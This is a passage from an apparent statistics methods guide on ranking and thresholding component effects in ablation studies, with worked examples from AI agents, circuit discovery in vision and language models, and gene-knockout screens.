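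Authors often want to name only the top few components. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses rank ranges to classify each item as certainly in the top *K*, certainly outside it, or unresolved. For the top three in the invented study, A and B are in, E is out, and C and D are unresolved, even though C is third in the sorted table.

Authors who care about only one component, chosen in advance, need to correct only for its comparisons with the other four. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, point out that this isn't enough for a claim about which item comes first or second, because any of the items could have taken that place. Such a claim needs 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct at once, which correcting across all ten tests provides.

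#### Why bootstrapped ranks can mislead

The bootstrap seems an easier way to get these ranges. The researcher ranks the five effects in each resample of the questions and takes the middle 95% of each component's ranks as its range. In the invented study, B outranks C in about three quarters of the resamples, and D outranks C in fewer than 2%.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that this procedure can fail when some of the true values are equal or nearly equal. Suppose B and C had exactly the same true effect. If the study were repeated many times, each would come out ahead half the time. But the bootstrap resamples around the gap observed in a single study, so B might lead in 95% of one study's resamples and only 10% of another's, with every percentage about equally likely. A larger test doesn't help, because the typical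 observed gap shrinks at the same rate as its standard error.

Bootstrapped rank ranges are too narrow when more than two items are tied. Because institutions often differ only slightly, *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrapping their ranks. Many components also differ only slightly.

Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw smaller resamples, which makes the procedure less sensitive to small gaps. With 100 questions per resample instead of 500, B would outrank C in about 63% of resamples and C would outrank D in about 83%, so C's range would widen to include fourth place. However, the result depends on the resample size, which the researcher has to choose. Another solution is to bootstrap the differences between effects and derive the ranks from the intervals for those differences. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks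 using Multinomial Data* (2024) shows that this works in large samples, however many ties there are. For an ablation study with a handful of components, the corrected paired tests are probably the simplest choice.

#### The unit of analysis again

Rank ranges can also be too narrow because the researcher treated the wrong unit as independent. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent. Treating the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects left the average scores unchanged, but the ranges then overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

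### An agent study with four significant effects and no order

Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) tested both the separate effects of components and their ranking in YouRA, an agent that carries out machine learning research and writes a paper about it. They removed four components in turn: access to external tools, a permanent record of hypotheses and evidence, a separate model that controls the workflow, and a module that learns from failed experiments.

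Each version ran on ten research tasks with three Claude models, giving 30 matched cells. Four AI judges scored each paper from 1 to 10, and the intact system averaged 4.57. If a component had no effect, removing it would be equally likely to raise or lower the score in each cell. The test therefore flips the sign of each cell's difference at random, 100,000 times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

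| Component removed | Average drop | Adjusted *p*-value | Drop with Sonnet 4.5 | Drop with Opus 4.5 | Drop with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | 1.13 | < 0.001 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Permanent record | 1.13 | 0.004 | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Separate controller | 1.12 | 0.003 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Learning from failures | 0.87 | 0.007 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

All four drops are significant after Holm's correction. Woo and colleagues then compared the drops with one another in six more tests, and every adjusted *p*-value was 1.00. They concluded that each component contributes but the data don't support a ranking. Each component could hold any rank from 1 to 4 under the counting rule above.

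This doesn't show that the components are equally important. The widest gap, 0.27 points between tool access and learning from failures, had an unadjusted *p*-value of 0.17. Based on that *p*-value, a study would need roughly 120 cells for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, before any correction. The order also changes with the underlying model. Removing the controller causes the largest drop with Sonnet 4.5 and the smallest with Sonnet 4.6, so even unlimited data might not produce a single order.

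The evidence for the fourth component is also weaker than its adjusted *p*-value suggests. Without learning from failures, the agent scored lower in 17 cells, higher in 11 and the same in two, which gives a sign-test *p*-value of 0.35. The sign-flip test reaches significance because it accounts for the size of each difference, and the losses were larger than the gains. Each task appears three times, once per model, so the 30 cells probably provide less independent evidence than 30 different tasks would.

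### A component table that can't support a ranking

Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AblateCell*, built an agent that reproduces a published model and then ablates it. They applied it to CPA, GEARS and BioLORD, which predict how gene activity in cells changes under conditions such as an altered gene or an infection. Their component table lists mean "rewards", which they also plot as component importance. Readers could easily take these rewards to be effects.

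The reward helps the agent choose its next experiment. It equals the absolute size of the effect minus 0.01 times the GPU-hours used. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a change that improves the model is rewarded as much as one that damages it equally, and noise around a zero effect gives a positive average. The main metric is the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity. The largest change in correlation in the table is 0.09, but the listed rewards run from 1.5 to 7.6, so they must be on some other scale.

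The table also gives the number of trials per component and the largest change in each metric. A trial can switch off, rescale or replace a component, so the spread between trials isn't only noise between runs. The results for GEARS are below, where error is the mean squared error of the predictions, so an increase means the predictions got worse.

| GEARS component | Trials | Mean reward | Reported 95% interval | Largest change in error |
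|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step that combines several gene alterations | 4 | 7.6 | 5.4 to 9.7 | −4.9% |
| Network for gene alterations | 7 | 6.7 | 5.6 to 7.8 | +89.7% |
| Network for genes | 7 | 6.6 | 5.5 to 7.7 | +14.2% |
| Learned gene representations | 4 | 4.1 | 2.9 to 5.3 | −1.7% |
| Graph of similar gene alterations | 4 | 3.8 | 2.7 to 4.8 | +2.3% |
| Graph of genes active together | 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 4.5 | −1.6% |

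Ranking components by reward does not rank them by how much ablating them raises the error. For the component with the highest reward, the largest change in error was an improvement. In BioLORD, a classification module has a reward of 6.5, although no trial on it changed the error by more than 0.05%, while a component whose ablation raised the error by 63% has a reward of 5.3.

The reported intervals don't support the ranking. With two to eight trials per row, a 95% interval for the mean should use the multipliers of Student's *t* distribution, but three of the 18 intervals don't match that calculation. For CPA's encoder, two trials with a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.36 give an interval of −1.2 to 5.2, but the table reports 1.98 to 2.65. Two other CPA components have the same number of trials, mean and standard deviation, but different intervals.

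A more serious problem is that the standard deviation is 18% of the mean in all 18 rows. A standard deviation estimated from four trials is typically off by about 40%, so in real measurements that percentage would vary far more from row to row. Until the pattern is explained using the trial results, the intervals aren't usable evidence about the order, even where the arithmetic is right.

The table also lists only six of the ten components that Xia and colleagues describe for GEARS, and five of the seven for BioLORD. One of the missing BioLORD components is the choice of output distribution, which they describe as among those with the highest rewards. The 89.7% rise in error is still good reason to think that GEARS depends on its network for gene alterations, although that figure comes from the most extreme of seven trials.

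### Why the largest effect is usually too large

Choosing the most extreme of several noisy results favours those exaggerated by noise as well as those with large true effects. Suppose 144 attention heads all have a true effect of zero, and each effect is measured independently with a standard error of 1 point. The largest measured effect will still be about 2.6 points on average, so the top-ranked head will look important because of noise alone.

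The bias is larger when the components' true effects are closer together. If B and C in the invented study had the same true effect, the larger of their two measured effects would be about 0.5 points too high on average. A's lead over B is 7.0 points with a standard error of 1.7, so luck probably had little to do with A ranking first. The bias also affects any list that includes only significant results, because an effect inflated by noise is more likely to pass the test. The "largest change" column in AblateCell's table has a further bias, because a component with seven trials has more chances to produce an extreme result than one with two.

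Researchers can avoid the bias by using one set of questions to find the top component and another to measure its effect. The second measurement isn't biased upward because it wasn't used to choose the component. In the example with 144 useless heads, the winning head's average effect on new questions would be zero. If there are no new questions, researchers can split the existing ones at random before looking at any results. However, measuring B on 250 questions instead of 500 would increase its standard error from 1.5 to about 2.1 points.

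The new data have to vary whatever source of chance might have affected the ranking. If the top component in a retraining study might rank first only because one training run without it went badly, the researcher has to retrain both versions with new seeds. Similarly, if the ranking might be due to a lucky control draw, the researcher has to draw new controls.

### Different metrics give different orders

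Even a ranking with no sampling error would apply to only one metric. Kousar and Zia compared the content effects (real damage minus control damage) of the twelve MambaVision-T blocks under several metrics, including accuracy and the log-probability that the network gives to the correct category. The rank correlation between the content effects under these two metrics was 0.06, so a block's rank under one barely predicted its rank under the other.

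Blocks L3B3 and L3B2 had the largest content effects when measured by accuracy but ranked last when measured by log-probability. For L3B3, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 0.19 points more than the shuffled control did, but it lowered log-probability by 0.066 less. Both differences were significant after Holm's correction.

Both results can be true because accuracy changes only when a different category is ranked first, while log-probability also changes when the network becomes more or less confident in the same answer. MambaVision-T is unusually underconfident, with an average confidence of 61% and an accuracy of 82%. Removing L3B3 raises the probability it assigns to the correct category on average, but it also misclassifies slightly more images.

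To separate the two, Kousar and Zia also recorded the correct category's rank among the network's 1,000 scores, which doesn't change if the network only becomes more confident. On this measure, the controls did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablations. They conclude that the log-probability differences are mostly shifts in confidence.

The two rankings disagree less when the controls are not subtracted from the damage. Ablating L2B4, L2B5 and L2B6 then does the most damage both to accuracy and to the position of the correct category. The rankings differ further down, where L3B3 is eighth by accuracy and last by position.

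The choice of metric can also change the apparent order of components in agents. With Sonnet 4.5, removing YouRA's controller caused the largest drop of the four in the judges' soundness scores (1.73 points) but the smallest in their novelty scores (0.43). With only ten tasks, some of this difference in rank may be noise. Authors should choose the metric for the main ranking before they see the results, and report the effects on the other metrics beside it. If they choose it afterwards, they can put almost any component near the top, and each metric they tried adds to the multiple-comparison problem.

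## Setting a threshold for calling a component critical

A ranking doesn't show where the components that matter end and the others begin. Researchers usually mark that line with the word "critical", which can stand for three different claims:

- **The effect is not zero.** In the invented study, this holds for A, B and C, whose effects remain significant after Holm's correction.
- **The effect is large enough to matter.** This claim needs a critical threshold, such as 3 points, and a reason for choosing it.
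- **The system fails without the component.** This claim needs a definition of failure, such as a score no better than the 25% floor. None of the five components meets that definition, since the system still scores 68.0% without A.

AblateCell, by Xia and colleagues, conflates the last two claims. They asked three experts per model to rank the components by how critical they were, and used the rankings to grade their agent. Their guidelines defined critical components as those that fundamentally alter what the model does, "not merely degrading performance metrics". But they also counted a component as critical if ablating it changed the score by 5% of the baseline, which could be just that kind of degradation. The experts agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but that doesn't show which definition they used.

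All three claims are about removing one component at a time. A component that fails every test on its own may still matter in combination with another.

### The rules in use

Applied to the same invented data, common rules give three different lists:

| Rule | Components called critical (invented data) |
|---|---|
| Effect significant at the 5% level after Holm's correction | A, B, C |
| Effect of at least 3 points | A, B, C |
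| Effect of at least 5% of the baseline (4.0 points) | A, B, C |
| Effect of at least 10% of the baseline (8.0 points) | A |
| More damage than any of the 19 random control groups | A |
| Two largest effects | A, B |

Statistical significance guards against mistaking noise for an effect, and it requires no judgement about how large an effect must be. But it depends on the size of the test as much as on the component. Krishnamachari warns that with enough seeds any nonzero difference becomes significant. If D's effect stayed at 0.8 points, about 2,900 questions would make it significant before correction. On 50,000 images, the 1.13-point drop from removing L2B4 in MambaVision-T has a *p*-value below 10⁻³⁸, although Kousar and Zia found that random disturbances of the same size did at least as much damage. Authors can therefore get a component called critical by enlarging the test, or dismiss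 one by running a small test and reporting no significant effect.

A fixed threshold in points is easy to check and can reflect a real tradeoff. An operator who would accept 15 more wrong answers in 500 in return for a simpler system has a threshold of 3 points. However, authors can easily pick the number after seeing the effects. In the invented study, any threshold from 0.9 to 4.0 points selects A, B and C, one from 4.1 to 5.0 selects A and B, and one from 5.1 to 12.0 selects only A. Authors could get any of these lists with a round number that looks reasonable, such as 1, 5 or 10 points.

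Setting the threshold as a share of the baseline, as AblateCell does with its 5% rule, lets authors apply one rule to metrics with different units. In the invented study, removing C lowers the score by exactly 5% of the baseline, so C counts as critical, but it would not if the model without C got one more answer right. Like the agent's reward, the rule ignores the direction of the change, so a component whose removal improves the model by 5% also counts as critical.

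The choice of metric can also determine whether a component counts as critical under this rule. GEARS, one of the models that Xia and colleagues tested, has a baseline correlation of 0.9875. A removal that lowered it to 0.94 would not reach the 5% limit, although the gap to a perfect correlation would have grown almost fivefold. The model's baseline squared error is 0.0044, so an increase of only 0.00022 would reach the limit. Xia and colleagues use correlation as the main metric, but an author free to choose between the two could get either result.

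Xia and colleagues accept a reproduced baseline if it is within 5% of the published one, and they list different random seeds among the common causes of gaps between the two. If seeds alone can change a score by 5%, a 5% effect from one training run may be noise.

Authors can also set the threshold from the spread of control ablations, so that they don't call a component critical when any comparable removal would have hurt as much. But this tests whether the damage is unusual, not whether it is large. Ablating L3B3 in MambaVision-T did significantly more damage than its control, but only by 0.19 points. Weak controls make the threshold easier to pass, and so do few draws, because the worst damage from five random groups is usually less than the worst from 19.

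#### The pruning threshold in ACDC

ACDC is a method for finding circuits automatically, and its threshold is part of the search. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with all the connections between a network's components and work backwards from the output. At each connection, ACDC takes three steps:

1. It replaces the connection's signal with the signal from an altered prompt.
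2. It measures how far the predictions of the remaining network are from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. It deletes the connection permanently if the divergence has risen by less than the pruning threshold, τ.

In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

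An explicit τ makes thousands of decisions repeatable, but it limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, not the total rise. Suppose τ is 0.010 and three deletions raise the divergence from 0 to 0.006, then to 0.014 and then to 0.023. Each rise is smaller than τ, so ACDC deletes all three connections, and the total is more than twice τ. The formula in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares τ with the total divergence, which would have kept the second connection. Two papers can therefore report the same τ but use it in different rules.

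τ has no natural value either. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less faithfully, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* chose its values by trying a range. Conmy and colleagues also tried a range, and compared the results with circuits that researchers had found by hand. ACDC did well on several tasks but failed in some settings, and in one case the result changed with the order in which it visited the connections. Even when they used the KL divergence, ACDC missed attention heads that work against the right answer unless τ was very small. On a new task there is no known circuit to compare with, so a researcher could try many values and publish the most plausible-looking circuit.

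The threshold matters much less when effects are clearly separated. In tiny networks compiled from a program, Conmy and colleagues recovered the correct circuit with zero ablation whatever the value of the threshold τ, presumably because the unused connections had no effect. Trained networks have many small effects, so some will fall near any threshold.

A looser threshold doesn't always give a better circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) varied the threshold for including nodes in a circuit and ran four models with only the included nodes. In three of them, keeping more nodes preserved the model's prediction less often. The paper treats this as a failure of the method rather than a property of the circuit. It also notes that removing one more node creates a different network, in which later parts may compensate differently. Authors should therefore report results for thresholds above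 and below the one they chose.

#### Keeping the top *k*

A top-*k* cut selects the *k* highest-ranked components, or a fixed percentage from the top of the ranking. The cutoff doesn't depend on the units used to measure effects, and it makes circuits from different tasks the same size, so they are easier to compare. But it selects that many components even if none of them matter. If all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small were useless for a task, a 10% cut would still select 14.

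Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components under each of two discovery methods. With zero ablation, their measure of how much a model depends on its circuit averaged 0.56 for one method and 0.11 for the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar contrast between ACDC and a faster gradient-based method. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while the faster method's circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%.

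Authors can choose *k* to include a favourite component. With a percentage cut, they can also add obviously useless components to the list so that more of the others qualify.

### A verdict with three outcomes

If a component's true effect is at or very near the 3.0-point threshold, a rule based on the measured effect alone will misleadingly separate critical from non-critical components, since the measured effect will land above the threshold about half the time. A three-way rule based on the interval avoids this. A component is critical if its whole interval lies above the threshold, not critical if the whole interval lies below it, and undetermined otherwise.

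The researchers in the invented study set a threshold of 3 points before running any ablations, because that is the largest loss they would accept for a simpler system.

| Component removed (invented data) | Effect | 95% interval | Verdict | 99% interval | Verdict after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 8.7 to 15.3 | Critical | 7.6 to 16.4 | Critical |
| B | 5.0 | 2.1 to 7.9 | Undetermined | 1.2 to 8.8 | Undetermined |
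| C | 4.0 | 1.2 to 6.8 | Undetermined | 0.3 to 7.7 | Undetermined |
| D | 0.8 | −1.1 to 2.7 | Not critical | −1.7 to 3.3 | Undetermined |
| E | −0.6 | −2.4 to 1.2 | Not critical | −3.0 to 1.8 | Not critical |

A rule based on point estimates would classify A, B and C as critical. The data show that removing B or C reduces performance, but not that it does so by more than 3 points.

Five verdicts also give five chances of an error, and the Bonferroni correction for this is to use 99% intervals. D's interval then extends to 3.3 points, so D becomes undetermined. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same result. The *p*-value for D against a true effect of 3 points is 0.025, the third smallest of the five, and Holm's limit for the third smallest is 0.05/3 = 0.017. The uncorrected verdict on D would be fair only if the researchers had singled out D in advance.

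For B to clear the threshold, 1.96 standard errors must be smaller than the 2.0 points between its effect and the threshold. If the effect stayed at 5.0 and the same share of answers changed, the number of questions needed would be:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.1075 / 0.02² ≈ 1,030

Here 0.1075 is the variance of the per-question changes. C is only 1.0 point above the threshold and would need about 3,930 questions. These figures assume the measured effect stays the same. If B's true effect is 5.0, a new study with 1,030 questions would clear the threshold only about half the time, and it would need about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance.

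Authors must not count undetermined components as not critical. Otherwise they could clear almost any component by testing it on very few questions.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply a three-way verdict to circuits. They delete examples at random from the data, run a circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeat this many times. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, a component is in the circuit if the method selects it in more than 90% of runs and out if the method rejects it in more than 90%. They abstain on the remaining components.

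They prove that, with a stated level of confidence, the "in" and "out" verdicts would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples. For a confidence threshold *c* and a deletion probability *p*, that number is log(1.5 − *c*)/log *p*, rounded down. If both are 0.9, the verdicts stay the same after any four insertions, deletions or substitutions. In their language tests, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than the originals and were at least as accurate.

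The guarantee covers only the stability of the verdict. If the underlying method uses a top-*k* cut, a component that makes the cut almost every time can be certified "in" even if its effect is tiny.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A verdict of "not critical" rules out a large loss. An equivalence test also rules out a large gain, because the whole interval must lie within a margin on both sides of zero. In Krishnamachari's recipe, authors use the 95% interval and declare the margin before seeing the data. Many studies use the 90% interval, which corresponds to a separate 5% test on each side. Without correction, D and E in the invented study are both equivalent to zero with a margin of 3 points, but neither is with a margin of 2 points.

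The margin does much of the work, so authors have to justify it. Krishnamachari prefers a margin tied to something outside the result, such as a service requirement or a known noise level, over a round number. Kousar and Zia tried to do this for MambaVision. They wanted to show that the average content effect (real damage minus control damage) was negligible, and they chose a margin of 0.10 points. They gave two reasons:

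- **The spread of the controls.** Across the ten shuffled versions of a block's disturbance, the damage had a median standard deviation of 0.05 points and a median range of 0.17.
- **The size of the damage.** The margin is 30% of the average damage from removing one block, which is 0.34 points in MambaVision-T.

They also wanted to compare the margin with the variation between training runs, but only one trained version of each model size is public.

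The first reason is weaker than they suggest. They write that a content effect below 0.10 is smaller than the typical difference between two control draws, but with a standard deviation of 0.05, two random draws differ by only about 0.06 on average. The 0.17 is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws. The margin also applies to an average over twelve blocks, which should vary less than a single block. The result would still hold with a margin of 0.05, because the 90% interval for MambaVision-T runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points.

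Kousar and Zia set the margin after a pilot with one control draw per block, but before the main runs, which used ten draws per block. The pilot would already have given them a rough idea of the content effects, so their margin is less convincing than one set before any data was collected. But they couldn't adjust the margin to fit the final results.

They added the relative measure, the ratio of content effects to damage, because a margin in points favours models whose blocks do little damage when removed. They called a model equivalent on this measure if the upper 95% bound was below 0.5, which means that content effects account for at most a quarter of the squared damage. They set this second cut-off after the main analysis, in response to reviewers, and describe it as descriptive. The two rules disagree on two of these four models:

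| Model | Average content effect, 90% interval (points) | Within 0.10 points? | Content effects relative to damage | Upper bound below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | −0.044 to +0.016 | Yes | 0.20 | Yes |
| MambaVision-S | −0.038 to +0.019 | Yes | 0.42 | No |
| MambaVision-B | +0.016 to +0.058 | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |
| Swin-T | +0.02 to +0.12 | No | 0.24 | Yes |

The interval for MambaVision-B excludes zero but lies within the margin, so its average content effect is statistically significant but negligible by this standard. For the later stages of Swin-T alone, the upper bound on the relative measure was 0.497, so a cut-off of 0.49 would have reversed the conclusion for those stages.

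#### Reporting a bound instead of a margin

Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively and should instead report the smallest bound that their data support. For D, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.98 = 2.4 points. That is low enough for a reader who would accept a loss of 2.5 points but not for one who would accept only 1, and neither could judge this from a report that D passed a test at 3 points.

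Regulators of clinical trials still require a margin fixed in advance. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if readers consider the margin too large, and discusses what researchers can do if they didn't set a suitable one beforehand. Critics of data-dependent bounds point out that data always pass a test at a margin derived from the same data. Ng (2003), cited by Koobs and Koning, calculated that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass at that margin only half the time, and concluded that such bounds are exploratory.

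Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is a valid confidence limit and that a decision-maker can do more with it than with a pass or fail result. This is persuasive for ablation studies, where different readers will tolerate different losses. But an author has to fix the confidence level in advance. If the author calculates bounds at 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% and then picks the most attractive one, the guarantee no longer holds.

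Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values. An e-value for a margin is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the true effect is at least as large as the margin. A high e-value is therefore evidence that the effect is smaller than the margin. The 95% bound is the smallest margin with an e-value of 20 or more. These bounds keep a guarantee, on average, even if the author chooses the confidence level afterwards.

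For an ablation table, the simplest solution is to keep the threshold that the researchers fixed in advance and print the bound beside it.

### A minimum bar for stable circuits

Finding a circuit involves many separate decisions about what to include, so researchers also need to show that those decisions are repeatable. As a minimum, Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times, finding the circuit again each time, and requiring an average overlap above 0.8 between pairs of circuits. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of 100 connections share about 89. They recommend publishing circuits that fall short with a warning about their structure. They call the threshold tentative and say the field needs to discuss it.

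The average in their own experiments was 0.561, well below the threshold. Even rewording the prompts, a different test from the one the threshold is meant for, gave an average of only 0.799.

A single overlap threshold for all circuits is stricter for small ones, since changing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75. Some of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in a Llama model had only three to twelve connections. Very large circuits pass automatically, because two random selections of 90% of a network's connections have an expected overlap of about 0.82. Authors should therefore report the circuit's size and the overlap expected by chance. A stable circuit may also be unimportant, so meeting the threshold can't replace an ablation.

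### How gene-knockout screens anchor their scale

Biologists face a similar problem when they disable genes one at a time in cultured cells and measure how the cells grow, because a raw growth score has no obvious cut-off. DepMap, a public database of such experiments in cancer cells, scales its scores so that 0 is the median for genes known to be non-essential and −1 is the median for genes known to be needed by nearly all cell lines. Disabling a gene that scores −0.5 therefore has half the effect of disabling a typical essential gene.

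*Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens* assembled reference sets of essential and non-essential human genes and used them to measure the error rates of individual screens. It notes that nobody can prove that a gene is non-essential in every context.

Papers that use the same scale set different thresholds. *Landscape of Gene Essentiality in Cancer Cell Death Pathways* calls a gene essential if its score is below −1, *Gene essentiality in cancer is better predicted by mRNA abundance* uses −0.6, and *MicroRNA, mRNA, and Proteomics Biomarkers and Therapeutic Targets* treats anything below −0.5 as a significant effect. On this scale, −1 is the median score of the known essential genes, so a cut-off there would miss about half of them.

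DepMap also publishes the probability that a gene's score belongs to the essential group rather than the non-essential one. Unlike a fixed cut-off on the score, this probability accounts for some screens being noisier than others. A user on DepMap's forum asked for the best threshold in *Why is the Chronos dependency score smaller than -1?*, and the reply recommended using the probability for any yes-or-no decision.

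An ablation study could anchor its effects in the same way. In the invented study, removing a random group of attention heads lowers the score by 2.4 points on average, and that effect could serve as 0. Suppose that removing the layer that reads in the question lowers the score by 55.0 points, to the 25% floor. That effect could serve as 1. Component A would then score (12.0 − 2.4)/(55.0 − 2.4) = 0.18, and B would score 0.05. A is critical at the 3-point threshold, but the system still scores well above the floor without it.

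These anchors are weaker than the ones biologists use. The dataset in *Landscape of Gene Essentiality in Cancer Cell Death Pathways* covers 18,443 genes in 1,150 cell lines, so researchers can check a reference gene many times. A layer in one network usually has no exact counterpart in another, so the anchors have to come from the network being tested, and there may be only one or two.

### Whether every cut-off is arbitrary

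One objection to all these rules is that effects vary continuously, so any cut-off is arbitrary. Nothing important changes between 2.9 and 3.1 points. *HELP*, a method for labelling essential genes, makes a similar point and adds an "almost essential" class. This class is different from "undetermined" because researchers can measure an intermediate effect very precisely. Adding it also means setting two cut-offs instead of one.

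The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is a good reason to publish effects and intervals alongside any verdicts. Authors who call components critical still need to state their rule, because an unstated cut-off is just as arbitrary and readers can't check it. A threshold is easiest to defend when somebody has to make a decision, such as whether to delete a module that costs money to run. If no decision depends on the verdict, authors can drop the word "critical" and report the effects.

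Authors can also show how the verdicts depend on the threshold. *Gene essentiality in cancer is better predicted by mRNA abundance* did this for one of its cut-offs. It studied genes that only some cell lines need, and required each gene to be essential in at least 1%, 5% or 10% of the lines and non-essential in at least the same share. For the invented study, the corrected intervals give these verdicts:

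| Threshold in points (invented data) | Critical | Undetermined | Not critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D, E | – |
| 2 | A | B, C, D | E |
| 3 (fixed in advance) | A | B, C, D | E |
| 4 | A | B, C | D, E |
| 8 | – | A, B | C, D, E |
| 10 | – | A | B, C, D, E |

A component is critical at any threshold below the lower end of its interval and not critical at any threshold above the upper end. These verdicts are all correct as long as the interval contains the true effect, so readers can try any number of thresholds without a further correction.

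With the intervals in the table, the text needs only a short statement:

> Before running the ablations, we set the critical threshold at 3.0 points, the largest loss we would accept for a simpler system. We used 99% intervals to account for testing five components. A is critical, E is not, and B, C and D are undetermined. A remains critical at any threshold up to 7.5 points.

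## Removing components together

A component can look dispensable only because another component does the same job. In the invented study, removing D lowers accuracy by 0.8 points and removing E raises it by 0.6, so neither qualifies as critical. Suppose the researchers remove both together, and the system gets 355 of 500 questions right, or 71.0%. The joint effect is a drop of 9.0 points, so the pair is critical.

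| Invented data | E present | E removed |
|---|---|---|
| D present | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| D removed | 79.2% | 71.0% |

The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

interaction of D and E = 9.0 − (0.8 − 0.6) = 8.8 points

A positive interaction means each component can at least partly make up for the loss of the other. If the interaction is zero, the losses add up. A negative interaction often means both components are needed for the same step. For example, an agent may need both a search tool and a module that reads the search results. If removing either one lowers the score by 10 points and removing both also lowers it by 10, the interaction is −10.

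The interval for a joint effect is calculated the same way as for a single effect. If removing D and E turns 60 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, the standard error is 1.7 points and the 95% interval is 5.7 to 12.3 points. The whole interval lies above the 3-point threshold, even after a Bonferroni correction for testing all five components and all ten pairs, which widens it to 4.1 to 13.9 points.

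To calculate the interaction, the researcher adds the score without D to the score without E for each question, then subtracts the intact score and the score without both. The average of these values is the interaction, and their spread gives its standard error. If a paper reports only the three separate standard errors, their sum is an upper limit on the interaction's standard error. Here that limit is 3.6 points, so the lower end of the interaction's interval is at least 1.8.

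An interaction also depends on the scale of the score. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tests computer systems for security weaknesses. The intact agent completed 59 of 70 tasks. It completed 50 without a module that repairs failed commands, 46 without a module that prevents redundant actions, and 38 without either. The single losses are 9 and 13 tasks and the joint loss is 21, one less than their sum, so the interaction is −1 task. But if each removal cut the success rate by a fixed proportion, the agent without both modules should complete 59 × (50/59) × (46/59) = 39 tasks, so the joint loss is one task larger than expected. A difference of one task is well within the noise, but with larger effects the choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. The floor of the score also limits the joint loss, since two components that each lower the score by 30 points when removed alone can't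 lower it by 60 together if the baseline is only 55 points above the floor.

### What each design can identify

The designs below differ in which versions of the system the researcher tests. The counts are for five components and include every version, intact or reduced.

| Design | Versions | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | Each component's effect with the other four present | All interactions |
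| Adding in sequence | 6 | Each component's gain on top of those already added | Every other order |
| All pairs | 16 | Single effects and pair interactions in the otherwise intact system | Interactions among three or more |
| Fractional factorial (one half) | 16 | Average effects and pair interactions | Interactions among three or more, which it mixes with the others |
| Full factorial | 32 | Every effect and every interaction | Nothing among these five components |
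| Exact Shapley values | 32 | Each component's average share of the total gain | Which components interact |

Krishnamachari warns that changing one factor at a time can't reveal an advantage that depends on two factors together. A full factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of present and absent components, but each extra component doubles the number of versions. Ten components need 1,024 versions, compared with 56 for all pairs and 11 for leave-one-out.

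A fractional factorial design tests a chosen part of the full set of combinations. With five components, one suitable half consists of the intact system, the ten versions missing two components and the five versions missing four, so it includes no single removals. To find D's average effect, the researcher compares the eight versions that include D with the eight that don't. That average covers many badly damaged systems, so it can differ greatly from the leave-one-out effect. This half also can't separate the interaction of D and E from the three-way interaction of A, B and C, so the researcher has to assume that the three-way interaction is negligible.

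### Why a sequence of additions can't rank components

Many papers start from a simple baseline and add their components one at a time. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, include a mock table of this kind in a benchmark for AI research agents. An imaginary co-author has drafted the table, and the agent has to check it against configurations and logs before summarising it. Its figures are therefore an example, not findings about a real system:

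| Version (mock data from the benchmark) | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 61.2 | – |
| With A | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| With A and B | 67.2 | 1.0 |
| With A, B and C | 67.7 | 0.5 |

The draft is meant to show that module A provides the largest gain. It does in this sequence, but the table has no results for B or C without A. It therefore can't rule out that A and B correct mostly the same errors and that the system with B alone would also score 66.2. In that case, adding B first would credit B with 5.0 points and A with 1.0.

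The table gives a leave-one-out effect only for C (0.5 points), because C is the only module missing from an otherwise complete system. Measuring this effect for A and B would require two more versions, one with B and C and one with A and C.

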